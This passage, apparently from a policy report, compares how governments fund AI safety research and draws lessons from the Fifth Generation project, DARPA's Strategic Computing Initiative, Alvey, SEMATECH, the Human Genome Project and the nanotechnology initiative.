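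China comes closest to a central plan. In the *New Generation AI Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including making China a world leader in AI innovation by 2030. It called for machine learning that people can explain and that works well in new situations, and for China to be able to assess and control AI security risks by 2025. The plan did not give these goals a budget. The National Natural Science Foundation of China later turned the call for explainable AI into a major research programme on "explainable and generalisable" methods, and was inviting proposals by 2022, about five years after the plan.

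In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that China use AI throughout the economy and strengthen AI governance in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Chinese spending on AI safety is hard to compare with British or American spending, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A programme on *anquan* may concern the behaviour of models, the protection of data or the control of online content.

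Canada launched its own AI safety institute (CAISI, the same abbreviation as the American testing centre) in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The research institute CIFAR runs the part in which academics propose projects, and the National Research Council leads projects that the government requests. Some of CIFAR's grants go through the British Alignment Project. Four Canadian researchers received such funding, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two of them work. Canada therefore didn't have to build its own international selection process, but when AISI decided against a similar round in 2026, Canadians lost that route too.

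| Programme | Governing document | Who chooses | Money | Funding method | Areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, AISI | The institute's research agenda | Institute staff, with outside reviewers | £60m a year to 2029/30, plus £120m; the Alignment Project's £27m is partly private | Grants of £50,000 to £1m | Mainly control; also interpretability and some robustness |
| Britain, ARIA | Programme thesis, rewritten in May 2026 | Programme director | £59m to the end of 2027 | Calls for research teams | Secure software and hardware; some control |
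| European Union | Horizon Europe and its work programmes | Commission and member states | More than €90bn for all fields, 2021 to 2027 | Calls for international teams | Interpretability and robustness |
| China | 2017 AI plan and five-year plans | State Council; the science foundation for grants | No sum in the 2017 plan | Science foundation grants | Mainly interpretability |
| Canada | 2024 federal budget | CIFAR and the National Research Council | C$50m over five years | Grants, some through Britain | Mainly control, through alignment research |

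### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from different countries have also tried to agree on priorities. In April 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Bengio wrote with Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Lan Xue and others. It divides the field into development (building trustworthy systems), assessment (finding out how dangerous a system is) and control (monitoring and intervening once a system is in use).

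This division is based on the stages of an AI system's life, while the American one is based on types of research problem. Interpretability could be useful at any stage, for instance to check a model before release or to detect that it is deceiving its users. Control has a narrower meaning here than in DARPA's definition.

The Singapore Consensus has no fund and does not bind any government. The Alignment Project, which opened less than three months after the Consensus was published, uses AISI's own two questions instead of the Consensus's list. Researchers from rival countries could probably agree on that list because nobody had to give up money for it. The list is mainly useful for identifying work, such as measuring risk, that countries could share even while they compete. An agency would still have to decide how much to spend on each part.

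### Central plan, expert institute or programme director

A programme director can abandon a bad idea more easily than officials can change a national plan or a European work programme. Dalrymple needed only a few conversations to cancel a call, whereas officials have to consult many people who benefit from the old version. This can save a lot of money in a field where companies may solve a research problem before the grant arrives. But the method depends heavily on one person's judgement. Dalrymple admitted that his first thesis was wrong about how fast AI would improve, but a more stubborn director could have spent the £18 million anyway.

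Concentrating money also makes sense only if somebody has a good idea of what to build. ARIA's toolkit needs many teams to work on parts that fit together, and a director can insist on that. Alignment research has no agreed design, so AISI's approach of spreading money over 60 projects seems better suited to it. This approach brings in economists and physicists whose ideas one director might never consider. But £450,000 pays for a few researchers and some computing, and 60 separate teams will not add up to one large facility.

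An expert institute can also learn from the models it tests. AISI tests models before their public release, so its staff may see a new kind of failure months before it could reach a government plan. But AISI depends on AI companies' cooperation for testing and has accepted their money for grants. A ministry that writes a central plan can more easily stay independent of the companies, though it usually knows less.

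Central planning is slow and poor at choosing techniques. Governments learned some of this in the 1980s from Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey programme, which both tried to direct computing research. But a broad goal can outlast several generations of technology, as China's request for explainable AI did. That stability matters to a professor deciding whether to train doctoral students in interpretability, because a doctorate takes three years or more. AISI, by contrast, promised a possible second funding round and withdrew it about six months later.

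## What state computing programmes of the 1980s achieved

Most public programmes for AI safety research are too new to judge by their results, but three large computing programmes of the 1980s finished long ago. Japan began the first in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own a year later. The three programmes had different troubles, and parts of them went well. They only partly support the claim they are often cited to prove, that governments should not pick winners because officials are bad at guessing which firms and technologies will succeed.

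### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese trade ministry, MITI, started the Fifth Generation Computer Project to strengthen the country's computer industry with a new kind of computer for AI. Critics had accused Japan of copying American technology, and MITI also hoped to leapfrog the United States with something original, according to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009). The project ran for ten years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

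Japanese computer companies took part, but the technical plan came from Kazuhiro Fuchi and a few colleagues at a new research centre, ICOT. They based nearly everything on logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the computer works out the steps that an ordinary programmer would have to write. A hospital might enter the facts that a patient takes warfarin and that warfarin thins the blood, and the rule that nobody should take two blood thinners. If a doctor then asks whether the patient may have a second blood thinner, the computer looks for a chain of facts and rules that settles the question. If one chain doesn't lead to an answer, it goes back and tries another.

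ICOT bet that logic programming could serve as the basis for the whole machine. A hard question breaks down into many small inferences, so many processors could work on it at once, and engineers could design the hardware, the programming language and the applications around the same logic. In *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, a retrospective on the language he had helped to develop, Ueda (2018) called logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis". Such a plan is risky because every part of the project suffers if the hypothesis is wrong.

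Logic programming and parallel computing were hard to combine. ICOT had trouble, for example, using a logic language to handle cases where many programs can safely read a patient's record at the same time but only one may change it. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how ICOT moved away from Prolog, the best-known logic language, to languages in which the computer commits to the first rule whose conditions hold and never goes back to try the others. These languages made parallel work more manageable, but they lacked the automatic search for alternatives that had been much of Prolog's appeal.

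ICOT built its parallel machines, along with languages for them and trial applications in areas such as legal reasoning. The hardware reached about 100 million logical inferences per second, but ordinary computers overtook it. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a two-year follow-on project after the main project ended adapted ICOT's language to standard Unix machines so people could use it without the special hardware. ICOT gave its software away and closed in March 1995.

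The researchers who evaluated the project in 1992 were still impressed. *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* ranks the work "on par with the best in the world", and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallel computing. Some of the evaluators were close to the project, including one who wrote *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) and had spent a year there on a visitor's grant. They were also judging research, and an excellent research machine may be of little use to companies whose customers want ordinary computers. The historians Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, concluded that the project had done a lot for Japan's computing infrastructure but had not put the country ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

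The most durable result was probably the training of researchers. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, the project trained a generation of them in fields that Japan had neglected, and it accelerated related work abroad. Several of ICOT's researchers later worked for Japanese companies, which is close to what MITI had wanted, although the project was an expensive way to achieve this.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

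DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) announced a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The agency wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and reason, and it spent just over $1 billion on them between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman began their history of the programme under contract to DARPA, but the agency withdrew its support before they finished.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid, with shared facilities for researchers at the base and, above them, chips, then computers with many processors, then AI software. He wanted to fund these layers and find out what they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to persuade Congress, so he wanted military products at the top that would determine what the lower layers had to achieve. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a specialist in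 chip design, rewrite the plan. The final version contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, which Roland and Shiman think were incompatible.

DARPA planned one product for each of the armed services: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic pilot's assistant for the air force and battle-management software for the navy. It then worked out what each product required of the underlying technology. The vehicle, for instance, was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, so its vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million. DARPA set dates by which research on chips, computers and AI should close such gaps.

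The weakness was that work on the products started at the same time as the research meant to make them possible. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to demonstrate it in May 1985, three months before MIT received its contract for vision research. The company therefore used mostly off-the-shelf parts. The vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres at about walking pace, and DARPA had already scheduled a harder demonstration for November.

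Finding the road was much harder than expected. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and sunlight reflecting off pebbles in the road all confused the vehicle. One program worked only on flat ground, and another could handle hills but not curves. Because the next demonstration was always close, the engineers chose whatever would get them through it. University researchers were supposed to test new ideas on the vehicle but rarely got the chance.

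In a trial in November 1987, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic rubbish bins. A review panel visited the next day, and one member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the project as "too much demo-driven". DARPA cancelled the project five months later. The army had no requirement for such a vehicle and had shown little interest in it.

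Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile fitted out a van as a mobile laboratory. At first it moved at only ten centimetres a second, but the researchers had no timetable of public demonstrations to meet and could tolerate failures. A later version drove at up to 100 kilometres an hour on the highway. It used neural networks, a technique that DARPA's programme had discounted and that now underlies language models.

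The link between research and product was strongest in the navy's project. Staff at the Pacific Fleet used the test version of the software in their work and helped to improve it. Roland and Shiman call it the most successful of the original applications and attribute much of its success to the users' close involvement. That is plausible, but the navy had also asked for something easier. The AI programs of the time could already handle many planning problems, whereas computer vision was still poor. The review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that the programme's mixed results may be due to bottlenecks that nobody could have overcome, because many of its goals were premature. If so, the army's vehicle would have been disappointing even if the army had been more enthusiastic.

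Staff turnover added to the programme's difficulties. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left in 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. They conclude that DARPA obtained some valuable components but never connected them into the intelligent machines it had promised. They still think it probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme. They are more critical of how the programme ended. DARPA turned to high-performance computing and let the programme's name fall out of use, and Congress never asked what the billion dollars had bought. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review whenever it funds research on that scale.

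### Britain's Alvey programme

Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation went to Tokyo in 1981 to discuss it. The government eventually set up its own programme. A minister told Parliament that the computer industry, worried about foreign competition, had asked for a committee to look into joint research (Hansard, 1983). John Alvey, the head of research at British Telecom, chaired the committee. The programme aimed to keep British information technology competitive. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) gives its budget as £350 million over five years, with an end date of June 1988.

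The committee chose advanced chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and human-computer interaction. Teams from companies and universities then did the research together. According to Hansard (1988), two ministries and a research council provided the public money and managed the programme jointly. Although the government said it opposed picking winners and believed in competition, it had selected a few technologies and was paying rivals to collaborate. But the choice was much looser than Japan's. Software engineering, for example, has many competing methods, and a team could change its method without endangering the rest of the programme.

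Alvey's main product was collaborative research, so nobody could judge it by whether one machine worked. The research was also pre-competitive, which makes its commercial goal hard to assess. A result that every company can use may help the whole industry without giving any one company an advantage, and a company with poor products may fail even if its research was excellent. Evaluators also have to ask what the companies would have done without the money.

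Britain took the evaluation of its Alvey Programme seriously. In March 1988, three months before the programme's planned end, the National Audit Office published a value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*. Guy and Georghiou (1989) presented the programme's aims, achievements and lessons to a United Nations seminar in Geneva in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*. As the title implies, they studied the programme while it was still running so that managers could use the findings. The government then published the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), which is more than 200 pages long.

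The government had made the important decision three years earlier. Stansell reports in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a committee formed in 1986 proposed a $1.5 billion successor, with $700 million for applications. The committee's members came from government and universities and may have had an interest in more funding, but the split suggests that even supporters doubted whether research alone would lead to products. The government instead cut the scope and funding in stages from 1988, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*. Officials may have seen early findings from the evaluators, but they did not wait for the final report.

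### Choosing a problem and choosing a method

The advice not to pick winners does not distinguish between three decisions. A government can choose a problem to fund, decide in advance which method researchers should use to solve it, or choose a company to support. The 1980s programmes give good reasons to be careful about choosing methods and companies, but much weaker reasons to avoid choosing problems.

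In 1982 it was sensible for MITI to study how to make computers that could use human knowledge, but it was a mistake to tie ten years of work to one approach, logic programming. DARPA made a smaller error of the same kind when it dismissed neural networks. It also bought its researchers special computers for the AI language LISP just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations, though it corrected this quickly. Officials could not easily have known better in any of these cases. Logic programming had distinguished supporters, including Robert Kowalski, who later recalled that he was "delighted" with Japan's choice.

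The clearest example of picking a company came near the end of the American programme. DARPA had supported computers with very large numbers of processors, and by 1993 two of the companies it favoured, Intel and Thinking Machines, held about two-thirds of the commercial market for them. In May 1993 Congress's audit office reported that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software was still too primitive, and had taken no part in major purchases from the two companies' rivals. DARPA dismissed the responsible official in August, and a year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy. Yet Roland and Shiman count this type of computer among the programme's most visible successes, because it worked and found practical uses.

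A government that never commits to a method has difficulties too. ICOT's engineers could build hardware and software that fitted together because they had agreed on one approach. A hundred people spread over ten approaches would probably have built nothing of that size. Committing to one method is less risky when researchers already know roughly how to reach the target, as with the chip consortium SEMATECH or the Human Genome Project, but in 1982 nobody knew how to make a machine reason.

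Some of DARPA's best results came from support that left the method open. In speech recognition, Kahn had proposed a measurable goal, a system that could understand 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. Researchers met or exceeded the plan's goals for speech. The chip service MOSIS also let its users choose the problem. It grew out of a course at MIT in which Conway's students designed their own chips, sent the designs to a factory electronically, and had working chips to test within weeks. DARPA began funding the service in 1979 and kept it going through the 1980s, although it never became a commercial business. DARPA did not have to guess which chip designs would succeed, because researchers tested their own.

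One by-product was DART, a planning program that DARPA added after the original plan and that helped the armed forces organise transport for the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman report claims that DART alone justified everything DARPA spent on AI under the programme. They give no calculation, so the claims suggest that the software was useful but are not a reliable estimate of its value.

By-products are also a weak defence of a programme unless they are better than what the same money would have bought elsewhere. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, and wondered what might have happened if the agency had supported networking research instead. Roland and Shiman also regard the neglect of networking as the programme's great gap. But the web needed a network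 to run on, and DARPA had paid for the pioneering one, the ARPANET, years earlier, so the comparison is better evidence against DARPA's priorities in the 1980s than against public funding of computing.

### What carries over to AI safety research

The White House named interpretability, control and robustness as problems without prescribing a method. The evidence of the 1980s suggests that this is safer than choosing a technique. A government would come closer to MITI's mistake if it built a ten-year programme around one technique for interpreting models, because companies may change how they design models long before the programme ends. Other work had a decade to overtake ICOT's, whereas Britain's ARIA dropped its AI training work little more than a year after its programme began.

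The self-driving vehicle's troubles are also relevant today, perhaps more so than in 1985. A team that must show ministers a robust model in six months has a strong incentive to concentrate on the attacks it expects in the demonstration. The result would resemble Martin Marietta's program, which could find the road only on flat ground, except that Martin Marietta had no adversary, while an attacker will look for whatever the team left out.

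The navy's good experience is harder to repeat. The government paid for that research and one of its own fleets used the result, so officers could ask for changes and get them. The companies that run AI models are best placed to use a new method of controlling them, but a public funder cannot make them adopt it. The government has more influence where it buys AI systems itself, for instance for the armed forces, because it can make the method a condition of purchase.

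Judging by MOSIS, a government could do a lot of good by giving university researchers access to equipment they cannot afford. A public agency can buy computing power and share it out, much as it can with chip manufacturing. Access to the leading AI models is harder to provide because the companies that own them can refuse. They may worry about their trade secrets or about what outside researchers will find, whereas a factory that made a student's chip had little to fear from the design.

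Trained people will probably remain one of the main results of any programme, but they may not do the work the public paid for. MITI wanted to help Japanese industry, so an engineer who joined a Japanese company was a success. A government that trains interpretability researchers wants safer AI. If those researchers join AI companies, some will work on safety with better models than any university has, while others will make the models more capable or stop publishing what they learn.

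Finally, MITI learned from the market that its machines could not compete, because customers could see that ordinary computers met their needs. Safety research has no comparable signal. A company can sell a model with a weak safeguard for years, and its customers may not find out until someone attacks it. A public safety programme could therefore keep using a bad method much longer than ICOT did unless outsiders test its results.

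## What coordinated programmes in semiconductors, genomics and nanotechnology achieved

Three later programmes took less technical risk than Japan's Fifth Generation project. Their difficulty was getting organisations with their own budgets and aims to work together. The chip consortium SEMATECH and the Human Genome Project found fairly good ways to do this. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which most resembles a national AI research plan, relied on weaker ones.

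### How rival chip makers shared research

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of chips, and the Defense Department worried about relying on foreign suppliers for parts of its weapons. In 1987, American companies including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments formed SEMATECH to improve how they manufactured chips. It soon had 14 members. The department paid up to $100 million a year through DARPA, and the companies had to pay at least half of SEMATECH's total funding.

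Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each member paid dues of 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Many small companies stayed out, partly because of the dues and because they couldn't spare the engineers. Members supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff at the consortium's site in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months each.

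The members were still competitors, so they shared work on manufacturing but kept their chip designs to themselves. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes how they compared about 50 measures of factory performance anonymously, with each company able to recognise only its own figures. One company discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other member and used the data to get a lower rate. In *Federal Research* (1992), the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that many members had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

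The companies also agreed on common methods for testing new machines, so suppliers no longer had to adapt a machine so much to each customer. The visiting engineers took the results back to their employers, where they had enough standing to get colleagues to use them. Some engineers caused problems by arriving with pet projects from their own companies. SEMATECH eventually set up an investment council to limit the competition between managers for contracts.

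DARPA had a seat on SEMATECH's board but no vote, and Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research. The government gave grants instead of contracts with fixed tasks, but it still had some influence because it could attach conditions to the money. In 1988, for example, DARPA made SEMATECH promise to provide a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research.

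### The change of aim in 1989

SEMATECH began with measurable targets. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), it was supposed to show in 1989 that it could make chips in quantity with features 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and to move to 0.5 microns from 1990. The companies planned to spend more than 80% of the budget internally, much of it on their own factory for testing complete production lines.

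Then an internal study found that the members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate the suppliers might not survive, and better production methods would be of limited use if the companies had to buy the machines from Japan. SEMATECH therefore began paying American suppliers to improve their machines. By 1991 about 48% of its budget supported outside research, and a year later it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. GAO concluded that the companies should have studied their suppliers at the start and might then have built a cheaper factory.

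SEMATECH also lost some members over the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that the consortium was giving cash to equipment companies when it should have been developing processes for more advanced chips. The consortium had started with a common problem but had moved towards supporting particular companies. Its worst investment was $75 million for GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, which closed anyway.

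SEMATECH had also promised too much. Its first mission was to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992, but GAO expected the industry only to catch up with Japan in equipment by then. Japanese factories would still have lower costs because more of their chips worked. One member defended the ambitious goal as a way to motivate staff, which it may have been, but Congress was also using it to judge whether the programme was worth the money.

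### Did SEMATECH produce more research, or cheaper research?

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons why rival firms might want a research consortium. The first is that firms may underinvest in research that also helps their competitors. An agreement to fund it jointly could solve this, and members would then do more research. The second is that firms may all be paying for the same experiments. A consortium could replace up to 14 private experiments with one shared experiment, so members would spend less and learn just as much.

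To find out which was more likely, Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales from 1970 to 1993 at 71 American firms whose main business was chips. This restriction left only six SEMATECH members in the sample. The members' average share rose from 10.5% before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' average share rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%, but many of those firms were new and may have spent heavily on research for other reasons. The economists therefore adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide changes.

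After these adjustments, membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points compared with non-members. Applying a rough middle value of 1.4 points to the $20.7 billion that members in the sample sold in 1991 gives a reduction of about $300 million a year, which is more than SEMATECH's whole annual budget.

Irwin and Klenow thought the fall in research spending was probably a gain in efficiency. They were less sure that it justified a subsidy, since companies that can save so much by sharing research have a good reason to pay for the consortium themselves. They acknowledged that their method was limited because companies had chosen whether to join and because it could not show how SEMATECH affected non-members' spending. The results for productivity were too erratic to be informative.

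In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang reran the study with some of the original data and had trouble reproducing its results. Two sets of results were swapped in the published version. One estimated fall of about 1 percentage point almost disappeared, but another, which gave larger firms more weight, remained at about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 firms did not directly make chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but many of the estimates became less certain. They concluded only that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

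They also doubted that the fall, even if real, revealed much about SEMATECH's purpose. Two companies might need the same three experiments before either can start on a product of its own. If neither can afford all three but they split the cost, both can go ahead and each then spends more on its own product, so sharing increases research in this case. A subsidy may still be justified when companies share research, because customers may benefit from an invention by more than the inventor can charge them. The effect that I&K estimated at $300 million is therefore plausible in direction but doubtful in size.

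American chip makers recovered, but people still disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. CSIS credits it with helping to revive the industry, while the Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* denies that it "achieved lasting success". The timing counts against the favourable view, because profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips to microprocessors.

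The best evidence for SEMATECH is that its members kept paying for it after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. By then they evidently found it worth the money, but that doesn't show whether they needed public money in 1987 to risk working with their rivals.

### How the Human Genome Project used its targets

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the order of the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran the American part, and laboratories in other countries, especially Britain's Sanger Centre, did much of the rest. The agencies expected the work to take 15 years and wrote plans covering about five years each.

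Under the first plan of the Human Genome Project, researchers mapped landmarks along the chromosomes and looked for ways to sequence DNA at 50 cents a base before trying to sequence the whole genome, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project*. Collins and Galas's *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* extended the goals after three years because the technology had improved so fast. In 1996 NIH began a $60 million trial of large-scale sequencing at six centres, BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported. The centres expected to cover about 3% of human DNA in two years, and the project would attempt the rest only if the trial went well.

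By October 1998, laboratories had finished about 6% of the human genome. They could sequence about 90 million bases a year at about 50 cents each. At that rate, the genome's 3 billion bases would take more than 30 years and cost $1.5 billion. The agencies could therefore see how far they were from finishing and what had to change. They set a goal of 500 million bases a year at no more than 25 cents each, and moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003.

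The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* sets the final targets beside the results:

| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers, September 1994 |
| Sequencing capacity | 500 million bases a year | More than 1,400 million, November 2002 |
| Cost of a finished base | Less than 25 cents | Less than 9 cents, November 2002 |
| Mapped single-letter differences between people | 100,000 | 3.7 million, February 2003 |
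| Gene-containing part of the human sequence | 95%, at 99.99% accuracy | 99%, at 99.99% accuracy, April 2003 |

The accuracy standard was as important as the price. A base counted as finished only if the sequence had no more than one error in 10,000 bases, so a laboratory could not reach its target by working carelessly. The cost figures were less exact because laboratories calculated costs differently, but the fall from 50 cents to 9 cents is too large to be due to accounting differences alone.

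The planners also chose a goal they could reach. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* defined "complete" as covering the DNA that existing methods could copy and sequence, which would leave some highly repetitive regions unread. Scientists took until 2022 to fill nearly all of those gaps. Leaving out the hardest part was reasonable because the agencies announced the omission beforehand and the rest of the sequence was useful without it.

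The two agencies also reserved 3% to 5% of their genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers should be able to use genetic tests. NIH spent about $170 million on the project in 1998, so a 5% share would have been about $8.5 million. A fixed share protects such research from scientists in a hurry to spend the money on sequencing, but it gives the people doing the research no say over how the rest is spent.

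### Rapid release and a private rival

In February 1996 the leaders of the main sequencing laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put assembled stretches of more than about a thousand bases online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. Biologists usually kept such data until a paper was ready. The rules gave other researchers an early start and made coordination easier, since each laboratory could see what the others had done. Funders could insist on the rules because the laboratories needed their grants.

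Two years later Craig Venter, a former NIH geneticist, founded Celera, a company that promised to sequence the genome within about three years. Celera would break the entire genome into random fragments, read them, and reassemble them by computer. The public laboratories first worked out where larger pieces belonged, which was slower but made assembly easier. In their October 1998 plan, the agencies welcomed private efforts but warned that Celera's method might run into serious assembly problems.

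Competition probably made the public project faster. In the same plan, the agencies promised a rough draft by the end of 2001, and they had one by June 2000. But Celera does not deserve credit for all of the acceleration, because sequencing had also become cheaper and the 1996 trial had prepared laboratories to expand. A simple comparison of costs is also unfair to the public project. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* pointed out that public money paid not only for the human sequence but also for maps, new methods and the genomes of other organisms. Celera could also use the public data, which the Bermuda rules made available to everyone.

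The company restricted the use of its data for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams later compared these genes with others and estimated that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. A private rival may therefore help the public get a result sooner but make it less useful. The damage here was temporary because the public laboratories carried on.

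### Nanotechnology and the problem of relabelled research

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Nanotechnology is the study and manufacture of things between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). It includes parts of chemistry, physics, medicine and electronics. The initiative has no central research budget, so each agency asks Congress for its own money. Officials from many agencies write a common strategy, and a small office helps them coordinate. Every year the government publishes a table of what each agency spends on nanotechnology.

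Such a table gives Congress a total, but each agency decides which of its projects to include. Agencies were already spending about $270 million a year on nanotechnology before the initiative's first budget, and they reported about $464 million in 2001, so more than half of the first year's total was not new. Some of the increase may also have been existing research under a new label, such as a chemist's long-running work on tiny catalyst particles. Even if the label was accurate, an agency could report growth this way without funding any more research.

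A clearer problem emerged in 2008, when Congress's auditors reviewed the 119 projects that agencies had reported as research on the health, safety and environmental risks of nanotechnology for 2006. They judged that 22 were mainly about something else, and many of those were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The annual total therefore overstated how much the government was studying the technology's risks. Totals for AI safety funding could be overstated in the same way, because a project that uses AI to find security holes in ordinary software can easily be counted under "AI security" alongside research on the security of AI itself.

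The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have reviewed the initiative several times. In 2002 they recommended a special fund for research across agencies, under the White House science office, and measures of whether the initiative was meeting its goals. Officials kept the separate budgets, and more than ten years later reviewers were still struggling to measure the initiative's success. Agencies could count papers, patents and students, but nobody could reliably estimate the benefits to the economy or public health from those counts.

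The nanotechnology initiative left useful facilities. The Department of Energy built five nanoscience centres open to outside researchers, and NSF funded a network of university laboratories with equipment that few departments could afford. Each project had a responsible agency and a budget. The shared strategy alone gave nobody the power to move money from a weak project in one agency to a better one in another.

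### What AI safety research lacks

The Human Genome Project had a measurable target, shared facilities and data, rules for releasing results, and funders who could enforce those rules. SEMATECH had most of these, although its rules at first favoured members. Suppliers had to wait a year before selling jointly developed machines to anyone else, until the consortium dropped the restriction in late 1991. The nanotechnology initiative had good facilities but no common measure of progress and no common budget. AI safety research is closer to nanotechnology in both measurement and budget.

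The most serious gap is that interpretability has no unit like the sequenced base. A base meant the same thing in every laboratory, other laboratories could check it, and biologists knew roughly how many the human genome contained. Interpretability researchers can count the parts of a model they have explained, but they do not know how many explanations would add up to understanding it, and some of those explanations may be wrong. Much of the work may also have to start again when a company releases a new model, whereas the human genome stayed the same while biologists sequenced it.

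Testers can measure robustness by counting how many of their attacks succeed, but the count also falls if they are bad at attacking. For control, researchers can count the harmful actions that a safeguard stops in an experiment, but they may not have thought to include the failure that matters most. Adopting a poor unit of progress would be worse than having none. If a funder rewarded laboratories for the number of model parts they explained, they would choose the easy ones. Genome laboratories could also start with easy stretches of DNA, but those were still part of the sequence that everyone needed.

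University researchers mostly publish their work, but AI companies have made no agreement to share results like the Bermuda rules. For robustness research, they probably should not copy those rules exactly, because a new way to break through a model's safeguards could help attackers if researchers posted it within 24 hours. Defence methods and failed experiments are better candidates for rapid release, and publishing failed experiments could save other teams from repeating them.

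Shared facilities also depend partly on AI companies, since public money can buy computing power but not access to the companies' models. SEMATECH worked because its members wanted better machines and so sent good engineers who knew their own factories. AI companies have a similar interest in research that protects all their models from attack, but less interest in outside tests of a particular company's model.

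Authority over funding is the easiest of the missing conditions to supply, because Congress could give one body a budget for interpretability, control and robustness in a single appropriation law. OSTP sets priorities but does not control the research money, although DARPA and NSF run AI Forge jointly. Another missing condition, a unit for measuring progress, cannot be legislated because researchers have yet to find one.

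## Deciding which research the state should pay for

If Congress gave one body a budget for interpretability, control and robustness research, its officials would still have to choose among hundreds of possible projects. They would also have to explain why taxpayers should fund work that some of the world's richest companies could pay for themselves. The usual argument for public funding comes from economics.

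### The case for public money

Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 argued that firms spend too little on research because others can use the resulting knowledge without paying. If a new way of monitoring AI agents cost $10 million to develop and was worth $4 million to each of five companies, together they would gain twice what it cost. But no single company would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. A company that developed the method would also struggle to sell it to the others because, as Arrow noted, buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

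Safety research seems to spill over even more, because some of the benefit goes to people who are neither rivals nor customers. If better monitoring stops a company's agent from attacking a stranger's website, the company earns nothing from the stranger's benefit. On this argument, companies will do too little safety research, and the state should pay for the rest.

American officials made a similar case in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), which invited comments on the research plan. They promised to give particular attention to areas that industry is unlikely to address, and noted that neural networks began in government-funded research. The neural network example is a good reason to think public research can produce valuable results, but it doesn't show that companies neglect safety today. The officials' 12 examples of possible priorities included robustness,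 security and reliability, but not interpretability or control.

Google, IBM, Anthropic and Amazon all sent comments, and industry leaders asked for robust research funding, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025). Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called federally funded research "a vital part of the technology innovation cycle". They may be right, but their companies benefit from public research even if they would otherwise have paid for it themselves.

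### What companies would do anyway

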